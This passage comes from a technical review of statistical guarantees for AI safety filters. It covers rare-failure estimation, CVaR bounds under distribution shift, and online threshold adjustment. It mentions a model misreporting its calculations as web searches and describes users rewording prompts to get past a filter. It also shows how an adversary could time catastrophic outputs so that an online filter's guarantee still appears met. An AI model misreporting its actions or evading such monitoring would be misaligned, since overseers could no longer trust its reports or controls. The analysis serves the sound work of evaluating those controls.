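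Williams and colleagues point out that a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million; the chance is about 10%. A large sample also doesn't help if the simulation is unrealistic. They predicted that GPT-5.4 would present calculations in its browser tool as web searches 1.7 times per 100,000 replies, but the actual figure was 35.2. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments.

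### Oversampling dangerous cases

For rarer failures, Williams and colleagues suggest importance sampling, which means testing more dangerous cases than random sampling would include and then correcting for the excess. The user multiplies each case's loss by a weight, equal to the case's probability in deployment divided by its probability in the test, and averages the results. The next section uses similar weights for populations that change after calibration.

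Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is about drug doses, and the chatbot fails on 1% of these prompts with a loss of 1 and never fails on other prompts. Its overall failure rate is one in 100,000. A random sample of 10,000 prompts would probably contain no failure. If the company makes half of the 10,000 prompts about drug doses, it can expect 50 failures, each with a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. The estimated rate is then 50 × 0.002 / 10,000, which is the correct one in 100,000. Without the weights, the estimate would be 500 times too high. Dividing the weighted estimate by 1 − β gives an estimated CVaR of 0.01 at β = 0.999.

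Oversampling has improved the estimate but not the guarantee. The other 5,000 prompts contained no failures, so by the rule of three their failure rate could still be up to 0.06%, and the CVaR up to 0.6. A random sample of 10,000 prompts with no failures would have given a CVaR bound of 0.3. Testing one kind of prompt more means testing the rest less, so if no failure appears anywhere, oversampling can't give a tighter bound than the rule of three gives for a random sample of the same size. It can do so only if the company has some other reason to believe that ordinary prompts are safe.

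The technique works best when failures cluster and the tester can find the clusters. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, calculate that measuring a failure rate of one in 100,000 to within about 10% takes ten million random tests. They studied school mathematics problems built from templates, with about 100,000 variants per template. On one template, 82% of the failures of the model gpt-oss-20b involved the fraction 2/7. Their method samples more often from values that have caused failures, and in the best case it needed 156 times fewer tests for the same precision. It needs some failures to start from, and Kim and colleagues left out combinations of model and template with too few. They could also run every variant to locate the failures, which nobody can do for open-ended conversation.

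In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) oversample a model's answers instead of its prompts. They alter the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more likely, then weight each answer by its probability under the original model. With 500 answers, they can estimate a probability of about one in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's weights, and they checked its estimates against only 10,000 ordinary answers per prompt, so estimates of much smaller probabilities have not been checked directly. The estimates also depend heavily on how a prompt is worded. Paraphrasing one question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender raised the estimated probability of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. We can therefore learn little about a population of users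 from a precise estimate for one prompt.

An importance-sampling estimate can also be zero for the same reason as an ordinary one. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) studies outputs with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. It reports that methods that search over prompts often find none that triggers the rarest outputs, so they return an estimate of exactly zero. Such a method can be correct on average but badly misleading in most runs.

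Testers can also reach rare failures in stages. They keep the most severe tenth of the cases, generate variants at least as severe, and repeat. Three rounds reach events with a probability of one in 1,000. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) use this method to estimate how often models produce extremely long or repetitive answers, with as few as 200 evaluations. Their prompts come from an artificial random distribution, and they warn that these probabilities do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in deployment. They also explain that red teaming, the deliberate search for prompts that cause failures, shows where a model fails but cannot supply such probabilities, because the search changes the mix of prompts without tracking how likely each one was. A company that adds red-team prompts to its calibration set without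 known weights no longer has a sample of its deployment cases.

### Extrapolating the tail

Extreme-value methods get more information from each case by measuring how close it came to failure. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability p that the model responds to each test prompt with a given harmful behaviour, which can be informative even if no sampled answer was harmful. They convert each probability to a score, −log(−log p), and fit a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score higher. They then extend the line to rarer prompts.

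For example, suppose one prompt in 100 has a p of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a p of at least one in 10,000. Moving to prompts ten times rarer reduces −log p by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If each further tenfold step does the same, one prompt in 10,000 has a p of at least 0.2%, and one in 100,000 has a p of at least 1.7%. The company would expect failures at full scale even though its 1,000 test prompts looked safe.

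Jones and colleagues tested the forecasts on prompts asking for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude.

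Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) set out the method's two assumptions in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*. The tail must stay close to the straight line out to the deployment scale, and the test set must include the kinds of prompt that will score highest in deployment. Schwarzer and Niekum tested the forecast on real user prompts marked as toxic, with p as the probability that the reply begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models.

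The prompts probably explain the difference between the two results. Jones and colleagues had a language model generate all the prompts for a substance from one instruction, so the test and deployment prompts were much alike. Real users' prompts are more varied, and a rare kind of prompt can be missing from the test set and still dominate the worst cases later. Angell and colleagues also report accurate forecasts of the worst case, but they split paraphrases of the same 309 questions at random between test and deployment, so nearly every question appeared in both.

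Schwarzer and Niekum respond by fine-tuning the model so that the forecast from a small test set matches the model's highest scores on a larger one. This reduced the squared forecast error about 60-fold in a game where users try to extract a password. On the toxic prompts, where the researchers tried to change the model as little as possible, the error fell about 3-fold. The training requires scores for sets of prompts as large as the deployment being forecast, so it makes most sense for a developer who will need many forecasts.

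None of these forecasts has a confidence level like that of the rule of three. They can still be the better guide when the distribution-free bound is 1, as it is for 1,000 cases at β = 0.999, because that bound is the same for safe and dangerous systems. Relying on them is most reasonable if the score tracks the actual harm, future prompts come from the same source as the test prompts, and the forecast reaches only two or three orders of magnitude beyond the test set. A company with 30,000 automatically scored cases can partly test this approach by fitting the line to 1,000 of them and comparing the forecast with the highest score among the rest. A close match would be weak evidence that the forecast holds for a billion cases, and it would provide no evidence about users who change their prompts to get past the filter.

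An alarming forecast justifies a stricter threshold or more testing, and if it turns out to be wrong, the system loses some usefulness. A reassuring forecast is a poor reason for the company to relax the threshold, because on prompts from real users the forecasts erred toward underestimating the risk for every model.

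## What remains of the guarantee when deployment differs from calibration?

The guarantees described so far require calibration and deployment cases to come from the same distribution. A difference between their distributions is called a distribution shift, and even a small one can raise CVaR a lot, because all the changed cases may fall in the tail.

### How far a small shift can move CVaR

Total variation distance is a common measure of the size of a shift. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. If the distance is d, replacing a share d of the calibration cases is enough to turn the calibration distribution into the deployment distribution.

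With losses between 0 and 1, such a replacement raises the mean loss by at most d. Almeida, Bravo and colleagues (2025), in *High Probability Risk Control Under Covariate Shift*, use this bound to interpret some of their results. For CVaR, a bound follows from the Rockafellar-Uryasev formula:

1. Let t be the VaR of the calibration distribution. The average of t + (L − t)₊/(1 − β) over that distribution is then its CVaR.
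2. This transformed loss lies between t and t + (1 − t)/(1 − β), a range no wider than 1/(1 − β).
3. Replacing a share d of the cases therefore raises the average by at most d/(1 − β).
4. In deployment, the average at this t is still at least as large as CVaR, as it is for every t.

Together, these steps give

CVaR in deployment ≤ CVaR in calibration + d / (1 − β)

Suppose the chatbot's population has the same proportions as the running example, with a loss of 0.5 in 2% of cases and 0 in the rest, and 1% of cases then change from harmless to catastrophic, with a loss of 1. The mean loss rises only from 0.01 to 0.02. CVaR at β = 0.9 rises from 0.10 to 0.20, the largest increase possible under the bound. At β = 0.99, the new catastrophic cases make up the whole tail, so CVaR is 1. A 1% shift can therefore void any CVaR guarantee at that level, however large the calibration set was. In the worst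 case, CVaR is more sensitive to a shift than the mean by a factor of 1/(1 − β).

The two binomial limits gave the company an upper bound of 0.17, which is 0.03 below its target of 0.2. That difference covers a shift in about 0.3% of cases. If a new kind of prompt made up 0.3% of traffic, a random sample of 1,000 recent prompts would contain no examples of it 5% of the time. At β = 0.99, the same difference would cover a shift in only 0.03% of cases, and the company would need a sample of 10,000 to have the same chance of finding a new kind of prompt that made up that share of traffic.

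A company that can put a limit on d can calibrate to a stricter target, α − d/(1 − β). With α = 0.2 and β = 0.9, this is possible only if d is below 2%. The bound is a worst case, and CVaR changes only if the distribution of losses changes. If a hospital's patients become older but the system's losses follow the same distribution at every age, CVaR stays the same.

### Where shifts come from

Many shifts between calibration and deployment result from ordinary events in a system's operation. A shift can change the inputs, the losses on the same inputs, or both. If only the mix of inputs changes, the user can give more weight to the calibration cases that have become more common.

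| Cause | What changes | Can weights correct for it? |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Losses on the same inputs | No, the company has to recalibrate |
| Edited system prompt | Losses on the same inputs | No, the company has to recalibrate |
| Another hospital | Mix of patients, perhaps also treatment or record-keeping | Only for the mix |
| New users | Mix of prompts | Yes, if the calibration set contains similar prompts |
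| Hostile users | Prompts, in response to the filter | No, because the mix keeps changing |
| The system's own decisions | Actions, perhaps also the cases that arrive | For the actions |

A company may not know that a shift has occurred, for instance if it uses another firm's model over the internet and the provider updates it. *Prompt Risk Control* (Zollo, Morrill and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to choose safe system prompts for such models, but its guarantee holds only while the model stays the same.

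### Reweighting the calibration cases

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the distribution of outcomes for any given input does not. Zollo and colleagues describe a hospital that wants a language model to summarise clinical notes. It has older notes from another hospital with human-written summaries, and recent notes of its own without summaries. The proportions of flu and heat exhaustion cases may differ between the two sets, but a good summary of a given note is the same in both.

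The correction weights the calibration losses as in importance sampling. The weight w(x) is the probability of input x in deployment divided by its probability in calibration. For CVaR, the user applies the weights to the transformed loss, with t fixed in advance.

Suppose 1,000 calibration cases consist of 900 routine cases, nine of which fail, and 100 difficult cases, ten of which fail. Each failure has a loss of 1. In deployment, half of all cases are difficult. A routine case then has a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 and a difficult one a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5. Weighting raises the failure rate from 1.9% to (9 × 0.56 + 10 × 5)/1,000 = 5.5%, and the estimated CVaR at β = 0.9 from 0.19 to 0.55.

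The weighted estimate is also less precise, because it depends mostly on the 100 difficult cases. A common measure of the loss of precision is the effective sample size:

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

The effective sample size here is 1,000² / (900 × 0.56² + 100 × 5²), or about 360. If only ten of the 1,000 calibration cases had been difficult, each would have had a weight of 50, and the effective sample size would have been about 40.

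For rare failures, even this measure is too optimistic. Suppose none of the 1,000 cases had failed. By the rule of three, the failure rate among difficult cases could still be as high as 3%, which would mean 1.5% of all cases in deployment. A random sample of only 200 deployment cases without failures would give the same limit. In general, the effective sample size for rare failures is n divided by the largest weight, which here is 1,000/5 = 200.

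### Why the weights are uncertain

Angelopoulos and colleagues proved that conformal risk control keeps its marginal guarantee under covariate shift if the user knows the weights exactly. They left estimated weights to future research. Nobody knows how probable a particular prompt or clinical note is in the calibration or deployment population, so users have to estimate the weights.

The usual method of estimating the weights needs only unlabelled inputs from deployment. The user trains a classifier to tell calibration inputs from deployment inputs, using equal numbers of each. If the classifier gives an input an 80% probability of coming from deployment, that input's weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4. The estimate can be wrong if the classifier doesn't account for a feature that affects the losses. Weighting also can't correct for a kind of input that never occurs in the calibration set, because there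 is no case to weight.

Some assumption about the weights is unavoidable. In *Certify or Refuse*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) study a system that may decline to answer questions. The operator wants it to answer at least a minimum share of them, with a limited error rate among the answers. They prove that if the operator knows only a ceiling on the weights, then for any valid procedure there are systems that comfortably meet both requirements but that the procedure refuses to certify at least half the time, however much data it has.

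### Guarantees with estimated weights

Zollo and colleagues extend the envelope method of Snell and colleagues to covariate shift. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Compute a range for each weight, such that all the ranges contain the true weights with probability at least 1 − δ_w. Use the midpoint of each range as the estimate.
2. Keep each labelled case with probability w/b, where b is at least as large as the largest estimated weight, and discard the rest.
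3. Build an envelope from the cases that remain.
4. Lower the envelope to allow for errors in the weights.

The lowered envelope bounds every quantile-weighted measure with probability at least 1 − δ − δ_w. The second step keeps n/b cases on average. In the example with routine and difficult cases, b is 5, so about 200 cases remain, half of them difficult.

They tested this on a chatbot with 40,000 scored responses to ordinary prompts and about 39,000 unscored prompts that people had written to provoke harmful answers. The risk measure was the median toxicity of responses to the second set of prompts. A bound that ignored the shift was 0.00078, which is invalid because it is slightly below the actual value of 0.00083. The corrected bound was 0.01541, which is valid but almost 19 times the actual value. The test shows little about CVaR, since lowering an envelope by a small amount ε may hardly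 affect the median but can add ε/(1 − β) to a CVaR bound.

The weight ranges also rest on assumptions. Almeida and colleagues point out that the method used to compute them groups inputs into bins and needs a smoothness constant, with no theory for choosing the number of bins or the constant. They instead treat the estimated weights as accurate, keep every labelled case, and multiply its loss by its weight. They prove that any valid test of the weighted mean loss in calibration is also a valid test of the mean loss in deployment. The proof requires the true weights, and the test they recommend also requires a known upper limit on those weights.

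In their first experiment, Almeida and colleagues split bank-account fraud data into three groups by credit risk to produce pure covariate shift. They aimed for a false-positive rate of at most 5% with 95% confidence. When they calibrated on the other two groups and ignored the shift, the 95th percentile of the false-positive rate across runs was about 10% for the high-risk group. For the other two groups, ignoring the shift made the system too cautious. The weighted method met the target except in one group, where it missed by about a quarter of a percentage point.

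Their second experiment used six styles of image, such as photographs, sketches and paintings. They calibrated on all six together and deployed on one at a time, with a target error rate of 10%. Even with weights, they missed the target for four styles. They conclude that the covariate-shift assumption does not hold there, so matching the mix of inputs could not fully correct the error rate.

### What errors in the weights cost

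*Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* separates the sources of error. In it, Lou and Luo (2026) multiply the random weights of Snell and Griffiths by estimated covariate weights. For losses between 0 and 1, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ over calibration sets,

mean loss in deployment ≤ α + (weight error × input dependence) + outcome change + sampling error

The weight error is the average difference between the estimated and true weights. Input dependence is half the largest difference in expected loss between any two inputs. The outcome change measures how much the losses on the same inputs have changed.

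In the example with routine and difficult cases, ignoring the shift means giving every case a weight of 1. The average weight error is then 0.9 × 0.44 + 0.1 × 4 = 0.8. The failure rates of 1% and 10% give an input dependence of 0.045. The product, 0.036, equals the difference between the unweighted rate of 1.9% and the true rate of 5.5%. For CVaR at β = 0.9, the error is ten times as large. If both kinds of case failed equally often, wrong weights would cause no error.

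A user cannot calculate the whole bound, because the weight error depends on the unknown true weights and measuring the outcome change requires labelled deployment cases. Lou and Luo therefore tested how often the deployed error rate exceeded the target, aiming for this to happen in at most 5% of calibration sets. All methods in the last two columns used estimated weights.

| Test | Shift ignored | Weighted, marginal guarantee | Lou and Luo |
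|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial regression data, 200 cases | 85–92% | 43% | 5.0% |
| Artificial data with several labels, 250 cases | 100% | 44% | 7.9% |
| Household wealth from satellite images, new countries | 26–29% | 19% | 1.6% |
| Clothing images, more difficult inputs in deployment | 100% | 45% | 6.5% |

The satellite results cover only data splits that passed a check for overlap between the countries. The marginal method guarantees only that the average error rate is at or below the target, and it was in these tests.

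More calibration data made the methods that ignored the shift fail more often. On the multi-label data, one such method exceeded the target for only 5.7% of calibration sets with ten cases, because its large safety margin happened to cover the shift. With 100 cases the margin was smaller, and the method failed almost every time. With ten cases, Lou and Luo's method found no acceptable threshold in 93% of trials, so it usually gave no certificate.

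Poor weights can cause a method to exceed its target while the effective sample size stays high, so the problem is easy to miss. On the clothing images, Lou and Luo also estimated the weights from the model's class probabilities alone, without derived measures of its uncertainty. With these weights, their method exceeded the target for 28% of calibration sets. The estimated weights were too nearly equal, which kept the effective sample size at about 80% of the actual size.

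### How often a certificate survives

Liu and colleagues add a margin for errors in the weights, assuming that the inputs fall into a fixed number of groups with one weight per group. In simulations of 1,024 combinations of shift, sample size and requirements, their procedure issued certificates in 583 combinations when the weights were known, but in only eight when they were estimated. None of the certificates was wrong.

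In one setting, the procedure with known weights needed 16,384 cases to certify every time, while the one with estimated weights needed 1,048,576, or 64 times as many. The two procedures also differed in other ways, so estimating the weights accounts for only part of this increase. The procedure with estimated weights needed more cases as the number of groups grew. With about a million cases, it certified every time with four groups, 72% of the time with eight, and never with 16 or more.

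In a test on real data, Liu and colleagues calibrated a question-answering system on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, and applied it to questions about news stories. They required the system to answer at least 60% of the questions and to be wrong in at most 10% of its answers. The procedure did not certify the system in any of the 2,000 runs, half of which used Llama-3-8B and half DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

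Later results on labelled news questions suggested that the refusals were justified. At a 10% error rate, Llama-3-8B could answer only about 5% of the questions and DeepSeek-V4-Flash about 21%. More calibration data would not have helped, because neither model was good enough. A simpler method that treated its estimates as exact certified Llama-3-8B in 99.9% of runs, although the actual error rate was 28%.

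### Failures during the COVID-19 pandemic

Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, measured a naturally occurring shift in a company's supply-chain data. The eight tasks included predicting an order's shipping conditions and payment terms. For each task, Lee separately trained 50 models on records from before February 2020, calibrated each on half of the records from February to July 2020, and tested it on later records. The prediction sets were meant to contain the right answer 90% of the time.

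Average coverage fell by between 0.1 and 77.1 percentage points. Coverage for payment terms dropped from 90.8% on held-out records from the calibration period to 13.7% afterwards, while coverage for the sales office was 99.9% in both periods. Each calibration set had more than 35,000 cases, so sampling error cannot explain the drops.

Standard tests detected distribution shift in all eight tasks, but the size of the detected shift was almost unrelated to the loss of coverage. This can happen because the tests compare inputs, while coverage depends on how the model's errors change. The model's reliance on its single most important feature was a better predictor of coverage loss, with a rank correlation of 0.85 across 16 tasks, including eight from other fields. Two of the three worst supply-chain tasks relied mainly on the sales document number, and the training and test data shared only about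 2% of these numbers.

Lee also ran the experiment on 2018 and 2019 data, where the coverage losses were 6 to 143 times smaller. This is evidence that the pandemic caused much of the loss, although these models had a shorter training period. The reliance measure is a warning sign and carries no guarantee. It worked for models built from sequences of decision trees but much less well for neural networks. One of the tasks above Lee's proposed danger level lost almost no coverage.

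### When the question stays the same

A shift can also change only how the model responds, while the questions stay the same. Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, calibrated four open language models on multiple-choice questions that each model answered alone. They then added to the same questions an invented conversation in which other models all gave the same wrong answer. Coverage fell from 90% to 73.9%. When the other models all gave the right answer, or disagreed with one another, coverage rose to about 94%.

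With a separate threshold for each model, coverage under unanimous wrong answers was 61% for Qwen2.5-7B and 90% for Gemma-2-9B. The two had been about equally confident when answering alone, so their confidence in calibration did not predict the difference.

Reweighting the questions cannot help here, because each question is as likely in deployment as in calibration and so has a weight of 1. Counting the conversation as part of the input would turn the change into a covariate shift. But the user would then have to know how often each kind of conversation occurs, and an adversary who writes the messages can change those frequencies at any time.

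When Hu and Su calibrated on questions shown with the wrong answers, coverage returned to 90%, but the average prediction set grew from 2.4 to 3.1 of the four options. A system that acts on its own only when a single option remains would have done so for 3.6% of questions, compared with 44.6% for models calibrated and used alone. Recalibration worked only because the researchers knew which conditions to calibrate for.

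### Shifts that the system causes itself

Some shifts come from a change in how the system chooses its actions. A company may train a new version of its chatbot to give more helpful answers, but its calibration data cover only what happened after the old version's answers. Each version is a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, and the probability that it chooses a given action is known. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) computes the weights from the ratio of the two policies' probabilities.

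Their method starts from a safe policy, whose average loss is known to meet the target, and a new policy that may perform better. It mixes them by limiting how much more often an action may occur than under the safe policy. For a cap c, the probability of each action is proportional to

min(new probability, c × safe probability)

Suppose the safe policy chooses action A 90% of the time and B 10%, while the new policy chooses A 20% of the time and B 80%. With c = 2, both minimums are 0.2, so the mixed policy chooses each action half the time. With c = 1, the minimums are 0.2 for A and 0.1 for B, so the mixed policy chooses B one third of the time. A very small c gives the safe policy, and a large c gives the new policy.

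The system increases c step by step from the safest value. At each step it computes the weighted average loss on the old data, including an extra worst-case loss for the next case, and it stops before the result exceeds α. If A fails in 1% of cases and B in 10%, the expected loss is 4% at c = 1 and 5.5% at c = 2. With 1,000 old cases in these proportions, the extra worst-case loss raises these to 4.3% and 6.0%, so a company with a target of 5% could use c = 1 but not c = 2. The weights at c = 2 are the same as for the routine and difficult cases earlier, so the 1,000 cases are again equivalent to about 360 equally weighted ones.

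The loss need not fall steadily as the cap gets smaller, so the usual proof of conformal risk control does not apply. For losses between 0 and 1, Prinster and colleagues prove instead that the expected loss is at most

α + max(α, 1 − α) × ε

where ε measures how much the chosen cap changes, in relative terms, when one calibration case is replaced by another. The guarantee is marginal and concerns the mean loss. With t fixed in advance, a user could apply the theorem to the transformed loss and so bound CVaR. At β = 0.9 and t = 0, the transformed loss can be as high as 10, so the added term would be up to about ten times as large. The theorem also requires exact weights. After several rounds of updates these take too long to compute, and the software uses approximations.

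In one experiment, a small language model proposed sequences in an artificial task modeled on designing biological molecules. Without control, more than 80% of its proposals soon broke the task's constraints. The method kept the violation rate close to the chosen target. With targets above 60%, it also found slightly better sequences than the uncontrolled model, probably because it wasted fewer attempts. Targets that high make sense for a computer search but not for a system that could hurt people. On three regression datasets, where a model chose its own training examples, the method held the violation rate to a target of 20% while the model's prediction error still fell.

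The method covers changes in the system's actions, but it assumes that the mix of incoming cases stays the same. A chatbot filter can change that mix. Suppose a stricter threshold blocks an extra 5% of answers, and every affected user rewords the prompt and tries again. The reworded prompts then make up nearly 5% of the traffic, and the calibration set may contain nothing like them. By the total variation bound, that could raise CVaR at β = 0.9 by as much as 0.48. The company knows its filter exactly, but it can only learn how users react from cases that arrive after the change.

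## Can the threshold be corrected while the system runs?

A company that learns how its cases turned out can use the outcomes to adjust the threshold. Online methods do this after every case, tightening the filter if the loss was high and relaxing it if the loss was low. Their guarantees hold for any sequence of cases, even if an adversary who knows the current threshold picks each one.

### Controlling an average

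Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, introduced the idea for prediction sets. Their method changes the nominal error rate from which it computes each set. A miss lowers that rate, which makes the next set larger, and a hit raises it slightly. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, apply the same rule directly to a threshold and to any bounded loss:

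new λ = λ − γ × (loss − α)

The step size γ sets how far each case moves the threshold. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, a harmless case raises λ by 0.005, and a case with a loss of 1 lowers it by 0.045.

After T cases, these steps add up to a total change in λ of γT × (α − average loss). Rearranging gives

average loss = α + (first λ − last λ) / (γT)

The average loss can therefore be far above α only if λ has fallen far. But λ can't fall far below 0, because a filter with a negative threshold withholds everything, so its loss is 0 and the rule raises λ again. Starting from λ = 0.5, the average loss over 10,000 cases is at most 0.0011 above the target, whatever the cases are.

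The proof requires a safe setting of this kind. Lekeufack and colleagues allow a delay before it takes effect, since a robot can't stop instantly. They require only that the average loss over some fixed number of rounds at the safe setting be no higher than the target.

A larger step size γ gives a tighter bound on the gap between the actual and target error rates, but the prediction sets may then swing between too small and needlessly large. Gibbs and Candès used γ = 0.005 to predict the volatility of 12 stocks with a target error rate of 10%. With these values, their theorem limits the gap to 181/T after T trading days. After 1,000 days, the bound still allows an error rate as high as 28%, and guaranteeing a gap of at most one percentage point takes about 72 years of trading. The method did much better in practice. On the four stocks where a fixed rate clearly failed, its error rate over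 two-year windows varied no more than it would if the errors were independent.

*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this guarantee weaker than the usual one because it covers only the average over the stream of cases. In a simulation by Lekeufack and colleagues, a robot had to cross a busy pedestrian area while keeping an average distance of at least two metres from the nearest person. With the smallest step size tested, it averaged 3.3 metres but still collided with someone. With larger step sizes, it crossed without a collision, although it came within 1.1 to 1.3 metres of people.

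### Adding a second update for CVaR

CVaR is not a plain average over cases, so the rule for averages doesn't control it directly. Chen and colleagues solve this in their 2026 paper with the Rockafellar-Uryasev formula. They call its trial cut-off c instead of t and let it change from case to case. Each round of their method, Rockafellar-Uryasev conformal inference, has four steps:

1. Apply the current threshold λ and observe the loss L.
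2. Compute the surrogate loss, c + (L − c)₊ / (1 − β).
3. Outer update: lower λ by γ × (surrogate loss − α), which raises λ if the surrogate loss is below α.
4. Inner update: choose the c that would have given the lowest total surrogate loss so far, plus a penalty for moving away from the middle of the loss scale. The penalty matters less as cases accumulate.

The outer update keeps the average surrogate loss near α, as the simpler rule does for ordinary losses. The inner update keeps that average close to the CVaR of the losses so far.

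Suppose β = 0.85, γ = 0.05 and α = 0.1, and nearly all recent cases were harmless, so c is 0. A catastrophe with a loss of 1 has a surrogate loss of 1/0.15 = 6.67 and lowers λ by 0.33, a third of its range. Each harmless case raises λ by 0.005, so 66 of them undo the change. CVaR also equals 0.1 when about one case in 67 is a catastrophe.

### The guarantee after 10,000 rounds

The main theorem of Chen and colleagues says that, after T rounds, the CVaR of the actual losses is at most α + C/√T. The constant C follows from two supporting theorems. For β = 0.85, γ = 0.05, α = 0.1, a starting λ of 0.5 and T = 10,000, the slack has three parts:

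- The cost of learning c is 5.67 × (0.75 + 1.67) × √10,001 / 10,000 = 0.137, where 5.67 is β/(1 − β) and 1.67 is 1/(4(1 − β)).
- The starting threshold and step size add (0.5/0.05 + 6.67 − 0.1) / 0.15 / 10,000 = 0.011.
- The average surrogate loss can be below the actual CVaR by up to 0.25 × 5.67 × √10,001 / 10,000 = 0.014.

The total is about 0.16, so the theorem guarantees a CVaR of at most 0.26 when the target is 0.1. In terms of catastrophes with a loss of 1, the target allows 150 in 10,000 rounds and the theorem allows about 390. The slack grows quickly with the tail level:

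| Tail level | 10,000 rounds | 100,000 rounds | 1,000,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.85 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| β = 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| β = 0.99 | above 1 | above 1 | above 1 |

No loss exceeds 1, so the theorem gives no information at β = 0.99 even after a million rounds.

Most of the slack covers runs where the threshold λ ends below 0. If c is still above α at that point, even a blocked case has a surrogate loss above α and pushes λ further down. If λ is at or above 0 after the last round, the proof gives much tighter bounds, with the average surrogate loss at most 0.001 above the target and CVaR at most 0.115. The operator can see the current λ, so they know which bound applies.

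The slow 1/√T rate comes from having to learn c, although Chen and colleagues attribute it to the nonlinearity of CVaR. The company can avoid it by fixing c at 0 and running only the outer update. The argument for averages then applies to the surrogate loss, and the slack after 10,000 rounds is 0.0017. However, the filter may be stricter than it needs to be. If every case had a loss of 0.05, for instance, CVaR would be 0.05 but the average surrogate loss would be 0.33, so the rule would keep tightening a filter that already met the target. Any fixed c up to α gives a similar guarantee, and the best value lies in this range when CVaR is on target, because VaR is never above CVaR.

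### Toxicity and portfolio experiments

Chen and colleagues tested their method on a chatbot filter with the settings above, using an automatic scorer in place of human raters. In the first of three sampling schemes, the mix of answers stayed the same. In the second it gradually became more toxic, and in the third it also jumped suddenly in both directions. CVaR settled near the target of 0.1 in all three, but it fluctuated more when the mix changed. The results leave out the first 100 rounds, when the method has had little time to adapt.

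They compared this with a fixed threshold, calibrated on the first 1,000 samples with their earlier L-statistic method. The fixed threshold kept CVaR well below the target in every scheme, so the online method made the chatbot more useful but not safer. The fixed threshold was too strict even when nothing changed, so drift can't fully explain the difference. The theorem covers an adversary who responds to the filter, but the experiment did not include one. Its two changing schemes followed schedules that did not depend on what the filter did.

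The second test divided a portfolio between the S&P 500 stock index and ten-year US Treasury bonds, with λ as the share in stocks. The loss was the negative of the day's return, and the target was an average loss of 1% over the worst 15% of days. From 1991 to 2025, CVaR over rolling 180-day windows stayed close to the target, with modest rises after the dot-com crash, in 2008 and after 2020, when the method cut the share of stocks.

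The comparison portfolio kept its share of stocks fixed at a level that met the target over the first 1,000 days. Over the whole period, its CVaR rose sharply in 2008 and after the pandemic. From 2009 to 2018, its CVaR fell well below the target because the first 1,000 days included the aftermath of the financial crisis. For 1991 to 2001, Chen and colleagues write in their main text that the fixed portfolio stayed substantially below the target, but in their appendix they write that it eventually exceeded the target.

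Strictly, the theorem doesn't cover this portfolio. The proof assumes that a threshold below 0 produces the smallest possible loss. This is true for the chatbot, but in the portfolio a threshold below 0 means holding only bonds, which can also lose money. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee the close match to the target, which is evidence only about those markets.

### What a good long-run record allows

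The rule needs the true loss after every round, but a company with a million cases a day can't rate them all. It could rate a random sample and update only on that, but the guarantee would then cover only the sampled cases. Late ratings are as much of a problem as missing ones. A hospital, for example, may learn only months later that its system missed a tumour. In the example with c = 0, four catastrophes in a row bring the threshold from 1 to below 0 if each rating arrives before the next case. If ratings arrive 1,000 cases late, 1,000 failures can pass before the threshold moves.

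Even with immediate ratings, the guarantee can hold while every answer that reaches a user is catastrophic. An adversary could supply a catastrophic answer with a very low toxicity score whenever λ rises above 0. The rule would then block everything for about 66 rounds, release the next catastrophic answer and start again. CVaR would stay near 0.1.

A company that has a certified threshold can use it as a cap, so that the online rule never makes the filter looser than the certified threshold allows. The upper bound on the long-run CVaR still holds, because capping the online rule's threshold never loosens the filter. The original certificate also holds if conditions stay as they were in calibration and tightening the filter never raises a loss.

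### Financial forecasts under dependence

Banks forecast VaR and CVaR every day, and their losses are far from exchangeable because volatile days come in clusters. Schmitt (2026), in *Taming Tail Risk in Financial Markets*, tested adaptive conformal inference and related methods on US stock returns from 2018 to 2024. The goal was for losses to exceed the VaR forecast on 1% of days. When adaptive conformal inference corrected a simple forecast based on the previous 500 days, losses exceeded the corrected forecast on 26 of 1,751 days, or 1.48%. Sixteen of those 26 days fell in the most volatile two-fifths of the period, where losses would exceed a correct forecast on about seven days. These counts are small, but they fit the theory because the method corrects itself only after it has failed.

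Schmitt's alternative gives more weight to past days that were recent and had similar volatility. With the same simple forecast, losses exceeded the bound on only 0.63% of days, but the average bound rose from 4.57% to 5.21% of the portfolio, which would mean holding more capital. The method has no long-run guarantee for arbitrary changes. The guarantee it does have weakens as the past days differ more from the current one, and the user can't measure by how much.

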